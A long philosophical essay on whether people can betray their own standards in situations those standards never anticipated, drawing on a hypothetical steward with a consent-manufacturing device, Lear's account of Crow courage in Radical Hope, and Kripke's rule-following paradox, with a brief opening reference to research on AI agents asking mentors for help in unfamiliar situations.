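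Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered surfaces and then finds a vase in its way. Its training leaves open whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. He wants AI systems to recognise such situations, ask for help and act cautiously until it arrives. Recognising them is difficult. In one experiment, an agent learned a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent jumped over it and kept going right. Plaut and his colleagues tested several ways for the agent to decide when to let a mentor take over. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. One of the two best methods was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, which worked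 only because running to the wrong place did no harm in this game. These results come from one simple game, but they suggest that an agent can act competently in a new situation without detecting that it is new, which would make a duty to notice such situations hard to fulfil.

### Whether people hold these duties or theorists add them

Swiss judges have a duty to fill gaps in a particular way because legislators enacted a provision that requires it. Even today not every country has such a provision, according to legalanthology.ch's *The Methodological Pluralism in the Case Law*, which summarises an essay by the former federal judge Hans Peter Walter. Nobody enacted anything similar for the steward's private code. Anyone who says she had a duty to consult people about the device has to show that she accepted that duty. She may not have accepted it, even if it would be good for rulers to do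 so. If she did not, her critics are again judging her by their own standards.

Ordinary behaviour provides some evidence that people accept other duties when their values give no verdict. Suppose a woman's will leaves the furniture to her son and the musical instruments to her daughter, and does not mention a piano that she used only as a sideboard. The son, who is the executor, decides that it is furniture and moves it into his own house before his sister arrives. If she says, "You might have asked me," he will probably be embarrassed, and he may well apologise while still insisting that the piano is furniture. Such an apology would make little sense if he thought his only duty was to follow the will.

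Researchers could test this by giving people two versions of the story. The piano ends up in the same place in both, but the executor asks his sister first in only one. The researchers would have to ask whether he broke his *own* principles, because people might disapprove of him without thinking that he did. They would also need to vary what he had said about his principles beforehand. If people accused him of breaking them even when he had always said that an executor should decide quickly and alone, they would probably be applying their own standards to him.

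Another argument does not depend on surveys. Someone who holds a standard must care to some extent about whether she is breaking it. If a man says that he always keeps his promises, but he never wonders whether a doubtful remark was a promise, or decides that it wasn't whenever keeping it would cost him money, he is committed only to keeping promises that are undeniable or cost him no money. On this argument, the duties to notice new cases and not to choose a reading for one's own benefit are part of holding any standard seriously.

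I think this argument works for those two duties but not for the whole list. A gambler with a strict code of honour may have no preference for reversible acts, because he admires people who stake everything on one throw. A hermit may hold himself to demanding standards without thinking he should consult anyone. So we need evidence from a person's own history before saying she had a duty to consult or to be cautious. We have some in the steward's case, since for twenty years she asked villages before she built anything. But she might have seen asking only as part of getting consent, not as something to do when she was unsure what consent was.

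### When the second-order duties also give no verdict

Second-order duties are stated in ordinary words, which can become unclear in the same situations as "consent". It is already uncertain whether the device's effects count as reversible. If the steward needs a further duty to settle that question, that duty might be unclear too, and she would need another.

Article 1 avoids this problem because a court can always take its last step. When there is no provision and no custom, a judge can still make a rule. But almost any rule she makes in earnest will comply, so she can hardly violate the duty except by not trying. Legalanthology.ch reports a similar complaint about how the Federal Court interprets statutes. The court gives no method general priority and decides in each case how much weight each one deserves, which critics have said amounts to having no method.

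It can also be unclear whether there is a gap. The Swiss code let a husband challenge the legitimacy of his wife's child but did not let the child do so. Von Overbeck explains that the Federal Court long regarded this omission as deliberate, but later decided that the code was incomplete and allowed some children to sue. The article had not changed, but a judge who followed the earlier view would have seen no gap to fill. Similarly, the steward may sincerely believe that her rule covers the device, because she requires a yes and has one. She will then see no reason to consult anyone about what the rule means.

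Claim (3) is only that *some* agents act wrongly by their own standards in a gap, so a defender does not have to show that second-order duties settle every case. The duty not to choose a reading for one's own benefit is useful here because it concerns the steward's reasons, which the device did not change. If she counted the villagers' yes as consent because she wanted the mill, she breached this duty whatever "consent" means. If her reasons were mixed, it may be indeterminate whether she breached it, but many rulers' reasons will be clearer.

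### When caution costs lives

A duty of caution seems harder to justify when inaction is dangerous. Suppose a flood that kills thirty people comes once every ten years on average, and the dam would prevent it. Each year the steward spends consulting the villages then leads to three more deaths on average. Her standard of leaving people better off requires her to count those deaths. As Sartre says, not choosing is also a choice, so she cannot avoid responsibility for them by saying that she had not yet decided.

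The preference for reversible acts does not help her much, because drowning is irreversible too. She would need a stronger rule, such as the philosopher Hans Jonas's view that gloomy forecasts of a technology's effects should outweigh hopeful ones. But she can make gloomy forecasts for both courses. One could leave a province of contented people who no longer have wishes of their own, and the other could leave an entire village under water.

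Plaut accepts that risks are sometimes necessary and argues that an AI system should leave those decisions to a supervisor, who may choose to take the risk. The steward has no supervisor, but she could give her deputies that role by agreeing to accept whatever they decided. She could also look for a compromise between using the device and doing nothing, as the court did when it let the builder continue but made him pay. For example, she could install warning bells while the villages were still arguing, and these would save some of the thirty people.

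If the river is already rising, she may not have time for any of this. So the duties to consult and to prefer reversible acts are best understood as applying only when following them would not require too great a sacrifice, and her standards may not settle how great is too great. The duties to notice that the case is new and not to choose a reading for her own benefit take almost no time or effort. Even with only an hour to decide, she can admit to herself that she has never faced such a choice and leave the mill out of her decision.

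A harder objection is that the charge seems too small for what the steward did. If she has changed what thousands of people want, it is odd to say that she violated her own values by failing to ask first or by thinking about her mill. Second-order duties can explain why one steward acted worse than another, but not why many people would be uneasy about both. The deputy who said "That isn't what we stood for" was not complaining about how the steward made her decision, and he would probably say the same about the steward who held the meetings, gave up the mill and tried the wall first.

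## The view that an ideal can outlast the practices that gave it meaning

The deputy said "That isn't what we stood for" without mentioning a rule. According to the fifth answer to the puzzle, his remark should be taken literally, because people hold ideals as well as the rules that express them, and someone can betray an ideal after the rules have stopped applying. This contradicts claim (1), that an act is wrong by an agent's own standards only if those standards condemn it.

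In *Radical Hope*, the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear (2006) gives the fullest account of how an ideal can outlast the practices that gave it meaning. He asks what became of courage among the Crow, a nomadic hunting people of the western United States, after they lost power and moved onto a reservation near the end of the nineteenth century.

### What the Crow lost

A Crow warrior won honour by "counting coups". He could plant a coup-stick in the ground in front of the enemy, after which he had to hold that line or die, or he could strike an enemy before killing him and later recount the feat to the community. According to Charles Taylor's 2007 review of Lear's book in The New York Review of Books, Lear explains that these acts mattered so much because the Crow's territory moved as they followed the buffalo, and they needed their rivals to recognise its shifting boundary. War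 also shaped the lives of people who never fought. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow about a century before Taylor's review, found that girls as well as boys were named after a famous man's exploits.

Then the buffalo disappeared and the US government outlawed war between tribes. In the late 1920s the last great Crow chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to the Montana writer Frank Linderman, but he would not continue past that point. He said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "After this nothing happened."

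Lear asks what would have to be the case for this to be true, rather than taking it as a description of depression. In the old days a warrior could plant his stick and fail to hold the line, but on the reservation he could not even fail, because nothing he did with a stick would count as planting it. Lear compares two people who cannot order a buffalo burger. One is in a restaurant, where the waiter tells her that there are no buffalo left. The other lives after restaurants have vanished, when nothing anyone says could be an order. The Crow were like the second person, because they had lost both the chance to perform a brave act and the concepts by which an act could succeed or fail as a brave one. Lear gives a strong form of claim (2) in a profile that Blue Corn Comics (2007) reproduced, where he describes enduring a period in which "the question of what is courage has no answer".

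Something similar could happen to the steward's practice of asking. She can still go to a village and ask about a dam, just as a man on the reservation could still push a stick into the ground. But asking used to give the village the power to stop her. Now that she can turn any refusal into a yes by morning, the village has that power only as long as she lets it.

### A thinner courage

Lear calls a conception of courage "thick" if it is tied to particular acts and settings, such as holding a line on a battlefield, and "thin" if it is not. He builds a thin conception out of Aristotle, who also thought that courage belonged mainly to the battlefield but described it as a mean between cowardice and rashness. Lear adds that people long for goods they do not fully understand, in a world where they can be badly wrong about what those goods are, and that it takes courage to keep pursuing them with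 open eyes. In this sense, a coward is afraid to look at his situation, and a rash person lashes out because it feels better than thinking. Both descriptions can apply to people who have no enemy to face.

Lear traces the beginnings of this courage to a dream Plenty Coups had at nine, when he went alone into the woods to seek one as part of a Crow ritual. Shuvera (2017) retells it in *The Chickadee Dream*. A storm knocked down every tree in a forest except one, which had a chickadee on it. The boy told the elders, and Yellow-Bear, the wisest of them, said it meant that the buffalo would go and white men would take control, but that the Crow might escape the fate of other nations by listening as the chickadee listens. In Crow tradition, the bird is weak in body but strong in mind, and it learns from other people's successes and failures.

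The Crow learned from the dream how to behave in the storm, but not what would be worth having after it. Lear calls the attitude it supported "radical hope", meaning hope for a good that people do not yet have the concepts to understand. Plenty Coups could not have said what would fulfil his hope, as someone hoping for the buffalo to return could, but he could still act on it. According to Taylor, he allied the Crow with the United States against the Sioux, Cheyenne and Arapaho, and explained that they had done it to save their country, not out of love for the white man. He led them into farming, and he told young people to go to university because white men could use their knowledge to oppress the Crow only while the Crow lacked it. He also led delegations that persuaded Washington to leave large territories under Crow control.

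Late in life, the Crow chief Plenty Coups laid his coup-stick at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier. In a review of *Radical Hope*, Tucker (2009) explains that Lear sees this as planting the stick, not surrendering it. The gesture kept a little of its old meaning in a setting where no warrior could use the stick.

The thin ideal makes it possible to describe how a Crow leader might have failed. Suppose another chief had signed whatever the government's agents put in front of him and forbidden anyone to talk about the future. He would have been a coward, even though he had no line to abandon. This would be a case of claim (3), because he would have fallen short of his people's ideal when none of the acts that used to define it was possible.

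Lear also considers the Sioux chief Sitting Bull, who led his people to victory at Little Bighorn and thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. He says both men deserve respect and does not want to decide between them. He wants to show only that Plenty Coups's hope could be legitimate rather than wishful thinking. Taylor thinks the book also shows that Plenty Coups had the firmer grasp of reality. A school lesson from the Montana Office of Public Instruction's *Hearing Native Voices* treats resistance and cooperation as different strategies that leaders adopted in the circumstances they faced. I think Lear is right to be cautious, because thin courage requires a leader to see his situation clearly and act on what he sees, and a leader who did that might still decide to fight.

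### Whether the loss was as total as Lear says

In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, Dreyfus (2009) argues that Lear confuses a way of life becoming impossible with its becoming unintelligible. A man who has lost the woman he loves can long to have her back, but a man who has fallen out of love cannot see what he saw in her and would be embarrassed if she returned. Dreyfus notes that both customers in Lear's example could miss buffalo burgers, so their old life is only impossible. It would be unintelligible to a former burger enthusiast who had become a crusading vegetarian and could not imagine why anybody would want one. The distinction raises the question of whether Plenty Coups put away his coup-stick because he could no longer fight, or because he no longer understood why people would fight over land and scalp each other.

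Lear (2009), in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman*, replies that the threat was to practical intelligibility, which is easy to miss if one thinks only about theory. *Spring, Week 5 Meeting* (2008), a reading group's notes on a talk he gave, records the example of a future city whose rulers have abolished all intimacy. A citizen may remember perfectly well what marriage was, but he cannot make sense of himself as a married man. Likewise, the Crow could remember what a coup was without being able to use the idea to decide what to do.

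This reply supports the fifth answer, since people can be nostalgic only for something they still value. The loss that Dreyfus describes would defeat that answer, because if Plenty Coups had come to find the old courage incomprehensible, he would have had no ideal left to betray.

In *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*, Sherman (2009) asks what it means for a nation to continue, or to stop, when it has lost the signs by which it used to recognise that it was continuing. She observes that Lear writes from the standpoint of people asking what it means for them to live well, not what they owe to someone else. That makes it easier to understand how someone could fall short without breaking a rule. But if the old signs are gone, it is hard to say what distinguishes betraying an ideal from adapting it.

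Lear can answer her only because some of the marks survived. The Crow still knew how to seek a dream, whom to take it to and what a chickadee was. Taylor wonders whether their religion also helped sustain the ideal. Plenty Coups believed that God protected the Crow, while Lear holds that radical hope does not require this belief. Taylor is not certain that people can sustain a hope with so little content unless they have faith in something, even if only in human resilience. The Blog of the APA (2022) reports that Lear's later work adapts Kierkegaard's account of faith to describe holding on to hope when ethical life is suspended, which lends some support to Taylor's suspicion. If Taylor is right, the thin ideal survived because the Crow's much richer religious beliefs supported it.

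### Whether the thin ideal was the Crow's own

The thin conception of courage comes from Aristotle and Lear, so one can fairly ask what makes it a Crow ideal. Plenty Coups spoke to Linderman through a translator, as Toole notes in a study of how Lear handles the evidence. Lear has never claimed to have recovered what Plenty Coups meant. In an interview, the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, he says he was trying to work out what Plenty Coups *might* have meant if he was telling the truth. The book therefore shows how a chief could have stayed true to Crow courage, but leaves open whether Plenty Coups understood himself that way. A possible case is useful for the puzzle, though it doesn't show how often real people hold ideals of this kind.

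In a review of *Radical Hope*, Chokr (2007) presses the point on Sitting Bull's behalf by asking how far the Crow's descendants are still Crow in their beliefs and practices, and whether the people survived only by ceasing to be Crow in any recognisable way. If they did, then when we praise Plenty Coups for his courage, we may be praising him for meeting a standard he helped put in place of the old one.

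The thin ideal can be the Crow's own even if other peoples share it, just as a farmer's honesty is his own standard even though everyone in the next valley is honest too. The argument depends on whether the Crow already accepted the thin ideal when the thick version still worked, and how they treated odd cases could be evidence of that. Suppose a warrior planted his stick while he was too drunk to notice the enemy. If the others laughed and refused to call it a coup, they were already distinguishing the act from the quality it was supposed to show. If they counted it without hesitation, they may have cared only about the act.

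A further problem is that a less specific ideal can survive more changes but also forbids less. Suppose the steward's rule about consent rested on an ideal of taking the valley people seriously. That ideal can survive the arrival of the device, but she could say she meets it by giving people a life they will be glad of. If her ideal was instead that the valley people should be able to stop her, then her standards already settled what to do about the dam, and the case does not challenge claim (1).

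The fifth view is therefore a separate answer to the puzzle only if it makes the stronger claim that an act can betray an ideal even though there was no verdict when the agent acted. On this claim, the verdict comes later, when people work out what the ideal requires in new conditions.

### Counting coups in Chicago

In the same interview, Lear gives an example of an ideal acquiring a verdict in this way. Nina Sanders, a Crow curator, put on an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago after a year of struggle over its design and who would decide what. At a ceremony afterwards, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear thinks this was literally true. He says Plenty Coups could never have imagined this use of the phrase, but would have understood it if he had lived to see it.

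Suppose that in 1910 a Crow interpreter had let a museum take his neighbours' shields because he found arguing tiresome. By the standard that people applied to Sanders, he missed a chance to count a coup. But did he fall short of Crow courage then, when nobody thought that arguing with a museum could be a coup?

A later event can coherently settle how to describe an earlier one. The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that the Thirty Years War began in 1618, though nobody at the time could have known it. But the claim that the interpreter failed by his *own* standards is about how his conduct related to what he valued. It does not become true because somebody later valued something else and used the same word for it.

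Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) supplies a possible link. In one of her examples, a student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, which mostly bores her now, and not for an easy grade. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic", meaning that the student only partly grasps the value she is pursuing and knows that the best account she can now give of her reasons is inadequate. An ambitious student who wants to impress her friends already understands her goal, but the aspiring student expects to understand hers only if she succeeds. She therefore treats the person she is trying to become as a better judge than she is now.

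Suppose the student spends the slow movements planning her weekend. Ten years later she loves those movements and says she was letting herself down. Her later standard has some authority over her earlier self, because she was already trying to live up to it.

The steward might have been like this if, in her first year, she had written in a diary that she did not fully know why she asked the villages, but hoped to learn from them what a ruler owed to the people she ruled. If she concluded after years of honest effort that nobody should manufacture another person's answer, that conclusion could show that she had betrayed what she was trying to learn. Another steward might have thought from the start that her two standards were complete. If she later condemns the dam, she does so by a standard that she neither held nor sought when she built it. Plenty Coups resembles the steward with the diary,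 since he was told in his dream to go and learn.

This may not deny claim (1), because the diarist arguably held a standard all along, which was to live up to whatever she would come to understand. But that standard could not condemn the dam on the day she built it, because what she would come to understand was not yet settled. Callard's theory supports a version of claim (1) that requires an agent's standards to condemn an act eventually, but not necessarily at the time of the act.

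### When an ideal has two heirs

An aspiring student could come to love the slow movements, or she could decide after much listening that they are sentimental and only the fugues are worth her time. People could also come to understand the steward's ideal in two ways. Suppose that a century after the dam, people in the eastern valleys believe consent is sincere contentment, while people in the western valleys believe it is an answer nobody has manufactured. Both groups learned the word from her officials, but western historians say she betrayed her ideal and eastern historians say she fulfilled it.

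One might hope that only one group has developed her ideal properly. Alasdair MacIntyre proposed tests for this sort of dispute in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), where he considers what happens when a tradition of thought meets a problem that it cannot solve by its own methods. He calls this an epistemological crisis. To overcome it, the tradition's members need new ideas that:

- solve the problem;
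- explain why the old ideas could not solve it;
- keep some fundamental continuity with the beliefs that had defined the tradition.

The western idea of consent does well on MacIntyre's tests. It settles what to say about the device, explains that earlier stewards never faced the question because nobody could manufacture an answer, and fits their habit of going home when a village refused. The eastern idea also settles the question and explains in the same way why it never arose, but it is continuous with the steward's other standard, that she should leave people better off. The tests would exclude many proposals, such as the idea that villagers consent to whatever makes them better subjects, but they may not be enough to choose between these two.

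Even if they did, they would show only that the western valleys had the better claim to continue the tradition. MacIntyre also allows that people may adopt a rival tradition because they see that it explains their failures better than their own can. If the steward's successors learned their idea of consent from a neighbouring province, they could have excellent reasons for it, but she would still have had no commitment to that idea when she built the dam. So a better standard does not automatically belong to the people whose standard it replaces. If the eastern and western valleys have equally good claims, there is no fact about which verdict is the steward's, and her act is as unsettled as when she built the dam.

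### Gauguin's gamble

Bernard Williams (a different philosopher from J. Robert G. Williams) gave the best-known example of a choice that only its outcome can justify. In the essay *Moral Luck* (1976), he imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to live where he thinks he can become a great artist. When he leaves, he can't know whether he has the gift. If he succeeds, his success justifies the choice, though his family may still have every reason to resent him. If an injury on the voyage stops him from ever painting again, his failure doesn't show that he was wrong, because nobody will find out whether the project was a good one. But if he arrives and paints badly, he was wrong to go, because he lacked the talent for which he sacrificed his family.

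This seems to be what the fifth answer needs, since nothing settled the verdict when Gauguin left, but his case differs from the steward's. Gauguin lacked a fact about his talent, while the steward is not short of facts. He already cared about good painting, and he could not make his pictures good by deciding to like them. A steward who gambled that the dam would hold back the river would be in Gauguin's position.

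Bernard Williams notices one way that success changes the standard as well as the facts. A successful Gauguin judges his decision to leave from within a life that has the meaning it does because he left, so he is unlikely to regret leaving, whether or not he should. Elizabeth Harman (2009) criticises reasoning from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it", using an example from Derek Parfit. A girl who has a baby at fourteen may come to love the child so much that she can't wish she had waited, yet waiting may still have been the better choice at the time. If the steward grows to love the lake behind the dam, that is similarly weak evidence that she was right to build the dam.

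### Making oneself right in retrospect

Suppose the dam troubles the steward, so she uses the device on herself and wakes up certain that consent never meant more than a contented yes. If an agent's later standards determine whether she was true to her earlier ones, then using the device has cleared the steward of betraying hers. Nobody should accept this, because the device produced her approval just as it produced the villagers'.

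She could do the same thing slowly, without the device. She might promote the deputies who admire the dam, commission schoolbooks that praise it, and leave the dissenting villager's notebook in a cellar. Thirty years later, schoolchildren learn that the valley first truly agreed on something when it accepted the dam. This standard of agreement has grown out of hers by small steps, and it might even pass MacIntyre's tests.

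Plenty Coups sent young people to university and persuaded his nation to farm, so the Crow who later honoured him had learned partly from him what to honour. If the Crow had died fighting instead, there might have been few people left to say that fighting was right. This gives some force to Chokr's doubt about whether history vindicated Plenty Coups. But ignoring every later standard that an agent helped to create would rule out too much. Teachers and parents also shape the people who will judge them, and we don't usually dismiss those people's judgements for that reason.

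A better condition is that the later judges could have ruled against the agent. The Crow met this condition. Plenty Coups gave his dream to the elders to interpret, and they might have read it as a call to war. When Lear first spoke on the reservation, an elder told him that the Crow were always fighting each other. The leader who said that Sanders had counted coups could have said that she hadn't. The steward, however, could not rule against herself after a night with the device.

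It will sometimes be unclear whether people meet this condition. Asking whether the schoolchildren were able to condemn the dam is much like asking whether the villagers consented to it, and it raises again the problem of which influences an idealised steward may undergo. But the condition immediately rules out the device, and it makes praise count for less the more control a ruler has over what people will think of her.

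Condemnation is different because the steward can't dismiss it as something she produced. If children who grew up with her schoolbooks decide that she betrayed the valley, they do so in spite of what she taught them. But they may be judging her by a better ideal than the one she held. To show that the ideal was hers, they would have to find in the diary and the twenty years of asking that she had been trying to learn something from the villages that she could no longer learn once she could write their answers herself.

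## Whether past commitments settle new cases, and who may say so

The schoolchildren who read the steward's diary would be judging an act from a finite record that was made when nobody had that act in mind. All five views require that such records settle at least some new cases. On the view that there is no violation without a verdict, an old rule against killing still has to cover a new kind of weapon. Someone who rejects readings that don't fit the steward's commitments needs those commitments to exclude something. Even a duty about how to choose, or an ideal that outlives its rules, has to apply in cases its holder never considered.

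In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) questioned whether any rule can settle new cases. Section 201 states the paradox that no rule could determine a course of action, because every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule. If so, every course of action can also be made out to conflict with it, and "there would be neither accord nor conflict here". For example, if a teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and tells a pupil to go on in the same way, some formula produces those four numbers followed by whatever number the pupil writes next.

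### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke turned the paradox into a challenge about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. He claims that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out as follows:

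*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* ⊕ *y* = 5, otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

The sceptic agrees that 68 + 57 is 125 and grants the woman a perfect memory of everything she has ever said, done and thought. He asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant plus. Her past answers don't make it true, because they would have been the same if she had meant quus. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes a passage in which Kripke admits that he never gave himself an instruction about 68 + 57, and that his past sums supply only a finite number of examples.

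A general instruction doesn't help either. If the woman learned to add by pushing two heaps of beans together and counting the result, the sceptic can reply that by "counting" she meant an operation that gives 5 whenever one of the original heaps contained 57 beans or more. A recording of the past would not help here, just as it would not help with the voter's half-drunk promise.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke wants an answer to identify the fact that made a speaker's word mean plus, and to show why that fact justifies her answering 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A fact that only explained why she will say "125" would not be enough. Kripke's sceptic examines many candidates, including mental images, special experiences and abstract meanings, and concludes that none of them succeeds and that nobody means anything by any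 word. Kripke himself thought this conclusion intolerable.

### The same doubt about consent

Let "quonsent" mean a sincere yes wherever nobody has the device, and whatever suits the steward wherever somebody does. For twenty years nobody had the device, so every village that gave or refused consent also gave or refused quonsent. The steward's habit of going home when a village refused is therefore consistent with her respecting either one. If she once told her clerk that the answer had to be the villagers' own, the sceptic can ask what she meant by "their own", since she had only ever used the phrase about people nobody had changed.

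The steward's cleverer lawyer might propose a reading like this, but should hesitate to defend it with Kripke's argument, because the argument doesn't depend on the device. Another invented word could agree with "consent" until last Tuesday and differ afterwards. Nothing in the steward's past would then forbid her to ignore an ordinary refusal on Wednesday. If the sceptic is right, every act falls in a gap, so nobody ever violates a standard or keeps to one, and the steward could not claim that she had asked faithfully for twenty years.

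Most philosophers do not accept this result, but they disagree about where the argument goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* suggests that one of the argument's main lessons is that facts about use leave meaning completely indeterminate unless some principle connects those facts to meanings. We can compare the main replies to Kripke by what each implies about the dam.

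### Dispositions, agreement, naturalness and training

One reply is that the woman meant plus because she was already disposed to answer 125, although nobody had asked her. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If a boy regularly forgets to carry, the simplest version of the theory implies that he is correctly computing some other function. A disposition also seems to concern what someone *will* say, while a meaning determines what she *should* say.

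In *The metaphysics of rule-following*, Schlosser (2010) defends a causal and dispositional account, following C. B. Martin and John Heil's realism about dispositions. On this view, a disposition is a real feature of a person, not just a summary of what she would do. She could be disposed to add numbers she will never live to read, much as a lump of salt is soluble even if it never touches water.

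The steward raises the same problem as the boy who forgets to carry. Once she owns the device and wants the dam, she may be disposed to call a yes "consent" even when the device produced it. If all her dispositions count equally, her calling it consent makes it consent. A theory that allows her to be wrong has to give some dispositions more authority than others, such as those she had when she had nothing to gain. Suppose that in her tenth year she had heard a folk tale about a king whose wizard could make any village agree to anything. If she would immediately have said that the king never had the villagers' consent, that is a reason to think her standard already excluded the device. If her answer would have depended on her mood, she probably had no settled standard for such cases.

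Kripke, in a reply he attributes to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about the individual. Other people may say that the woman means plus if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. If she starts answering 5, they may stop saying it. On this account, the deputies and villagers who learned the word "consent" with the steward are entitled to judge how she uses it. If nearly all of them refuse to call a manufactured yes "consent", they can say that she no longer means what they mean. If they are divided, their practice supports neither side.

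A weakness of agreement as a test for this steward is that she could use the device on everyone who disagreed with her, and the whole province would then use the word as she does. A defender would probably say that only the community's agreement before she changed it counts. That is sensible, but it assumes the disputed distinction between honest and manufactured agreement.

David Lewis proposed that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that a word refers to the most natural one that fits its use well enough. Plus is more natural than quus. Similarly, "green" refers to green things and not to "grue" ones, which are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Kripke had rejected an appeal to simplicity because simplicity can help us choose between two guesses about what the woman meant, but his sceptic denies that there is any fact to guess at. Lewis's proposal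 avoids this objection because he uses naturalness to explain what makes it true that she meant plus, not how anyone finds out.

If Lewis is right, the cleverer lawyer's argument fails, because quonsent changes when the device arrives as arbitrarily as quus changes at 57. But naturalness doesn't decide between the deputies' two readings. "A sincere yes that the asker did not manufacture" is a longer description than "a sincere yes", but it isn't artificial. Whether a signature is genuine also depends on how it came about, and the idea of a genuine signature isn't contrived.

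John McDowell rejects the sceptic's assumption that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. If it did, every interpretation would need another one to explain it. Wittgenstein also rejects this assumption later in section 201, where he writes that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this in what we call obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases. *The Paradox in PU § 201* reports the complaint that Kripke took account only of the section's first part. A walker who turns left at a signpost has been trained to follow signposts, and there is a custom of using them. She usually has no theory about arrows. Glüer and Wikforss (2009) observe that it is far from settled whether Wittgenstein's remarks on rules contain a new kind of scepticism, a social theory of meaning or something else.

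McDowell's view helps the deputy who said at once, "That isn't what we stood for." He may have recognised directly what their shared practice required, even though he cited no rule. But another deputy with the same training may say just as quickly that the villagers agreed. People normally follow rules by responding as they were trained to, but two people with the same training may respond differently to an unusual case, and their responses can't show which of them is right.

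### Concepts that nobody has closed

Even if one of these replies defeats the sceptic, a more limited doubt remains. In "Verifiability" (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most of our concepts of ordinary things have an "open texture", because nobody has defined them for every possible case. Someone who says that there is a cat next door knows what she means. But our use of "cat" has never settled what to call an animal that grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying.

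Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is unclear in everyday use, and a stricter rule could make it clearer. "Cat" may cause no trouble in everyday use and still leave unforeseen cases unsettled, and no list of further rules would anticipate them all. Wittgenstein similarly remarks in section 142 that the use of a word is clearly prescribed only in normal cases. His example is weighing a lump of cheese to fix its price, which would lose its point if such lumps often grew or shrank suddenly for no obvious reason.

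Kripke's sceptic treats 68 + 57 and the dam alike, because neither has come up before. Waismann's point lets us treat them differently. Addition never relied on the numbers being small, so 68 is not new in a way that matters, but the steward's practice of asking did rely on nobody being able to manufacture the answer. Claim (2) is about only *some* new situations, so it needs a doubt like Waismann's, since Kripke's would make the claim true of all of them.

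A practice can still settle a case after something it relied on has changed. For example, the steward's rule still forbids her to build after a refusal that she has manufactured. So the loss of a background condition is a reason to look for a gap, but it doesn't prove there is one.

### Room for misjudgement

Suppose the steward accepts that nothing settled whether a manufactured yes counts as consent, and concludes that she may settle it herself. She says that from now on her standard requires whatever she judges it to require.

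In section 258, Wittgenstein describes a similar attempt by a man who wants to keep a diary of a certain sensation, writing "S" on each day he has it. He can't define the sign in other words, and nobody else can tell whether he has used it correctly. He can only concentrate on the sensation and hope to remember the connection. Wittgenstein objects that the man has no criterion of correctness. Whatever seems right to him will be right, "and that only means that here we can't talk about 'right'." Checking one such memory against another would be like buying several copies of the morning paper to confirm that its reports were true.

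The steward is better placed than this man as long as she shares the word "consent" with other people. Her deputies can compare what she says this year with what she did before, and she can check her own records. She loses this advantage if she makes her present judgement the standard. She is then like a dieter who allows himself whatever strikes him as light food. He can still lapse by eating something that strikes him as heavy, but he can never be wrong about what his diet allows, because any cake that strikes him as light is within it.

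So the steward could still break her new standard through weakness of will, but she could not misjudge it. The father who prized privacy and read his daughter's diary did misjudge his standard, and claim (3) is meant to cover people like him. That claim depends on Wittgenstein's distinction, in section 202, between obeying a rule and thinking that one is obeying it.

Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, examines two ways a standard might require the possibility of error. One requires that the agent be able to violate the standard, and the other only that something would count as violating it, whether or not she could bring herself to do it. Fix reports Lavin's argument that the first requirement conflicts with constitutivism, the view that certain principles bind us because following them is part of acting at all. Constitutivists hold that the capacity to act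 is partly a capacity to follow these principles, and the first requirement would make it partly a capacity to violate them too. This is hard to accept, like the claim that being able to swim consists partly in being able to sink.

The weaker requirement seems to be enough for a personal standard. A ruler too upright to override a refusal still has a standard of consent, because overriding a refusal would violate it. She can *misjudge* the standard only if something besides her present opinion determines what it requires. That could be her earlier practice, the purpose of that practice, or the way other people use the word, and it need not be another person watching her.

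### An agent whom no one can correct

In *Man as the Measure*, a review of Kripke's book, Pears asks whether Robinson Crusoe's use of words might have slipped during his solitary years without his noticing. Suppose Crusoe resolves to do no heavy work on Sundays. In the first year he only mends nets. By the fifth he is digging, and by the tenth he is hauling timber, but he has never thought he was breaking his resolution.

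If Crusoe's original dispositions determined what he meant by "heavy work", he broke the rule on the Sundays he spent on timber. If only agreement with a community can settle what he meant, we can still treat him as a member of ours, as Kripke allowed, and compare his use of the words with our own. On either account, he made a mistake, even though he was alone and had nobody to point it out.

A ruler whom nobody dares to contradict is in much the same position. H. L. A. Hart pointed out that an official whose decisions are final is not therefore infallible, and the steward's deputies don't make her right by keeping quiet. The case is different if her word is the standard by definition, so that nobody *could* be right against her. Then nobody can charge her with misjudging her values, but she can't claim to have judged them correctly either, for the reason Wittgenstein gave about the man with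 the diary. A ruler whom nobody has contradicted for years could easily confuse the two cases and take the lack of criticism as evidence that she has made no mistakes.

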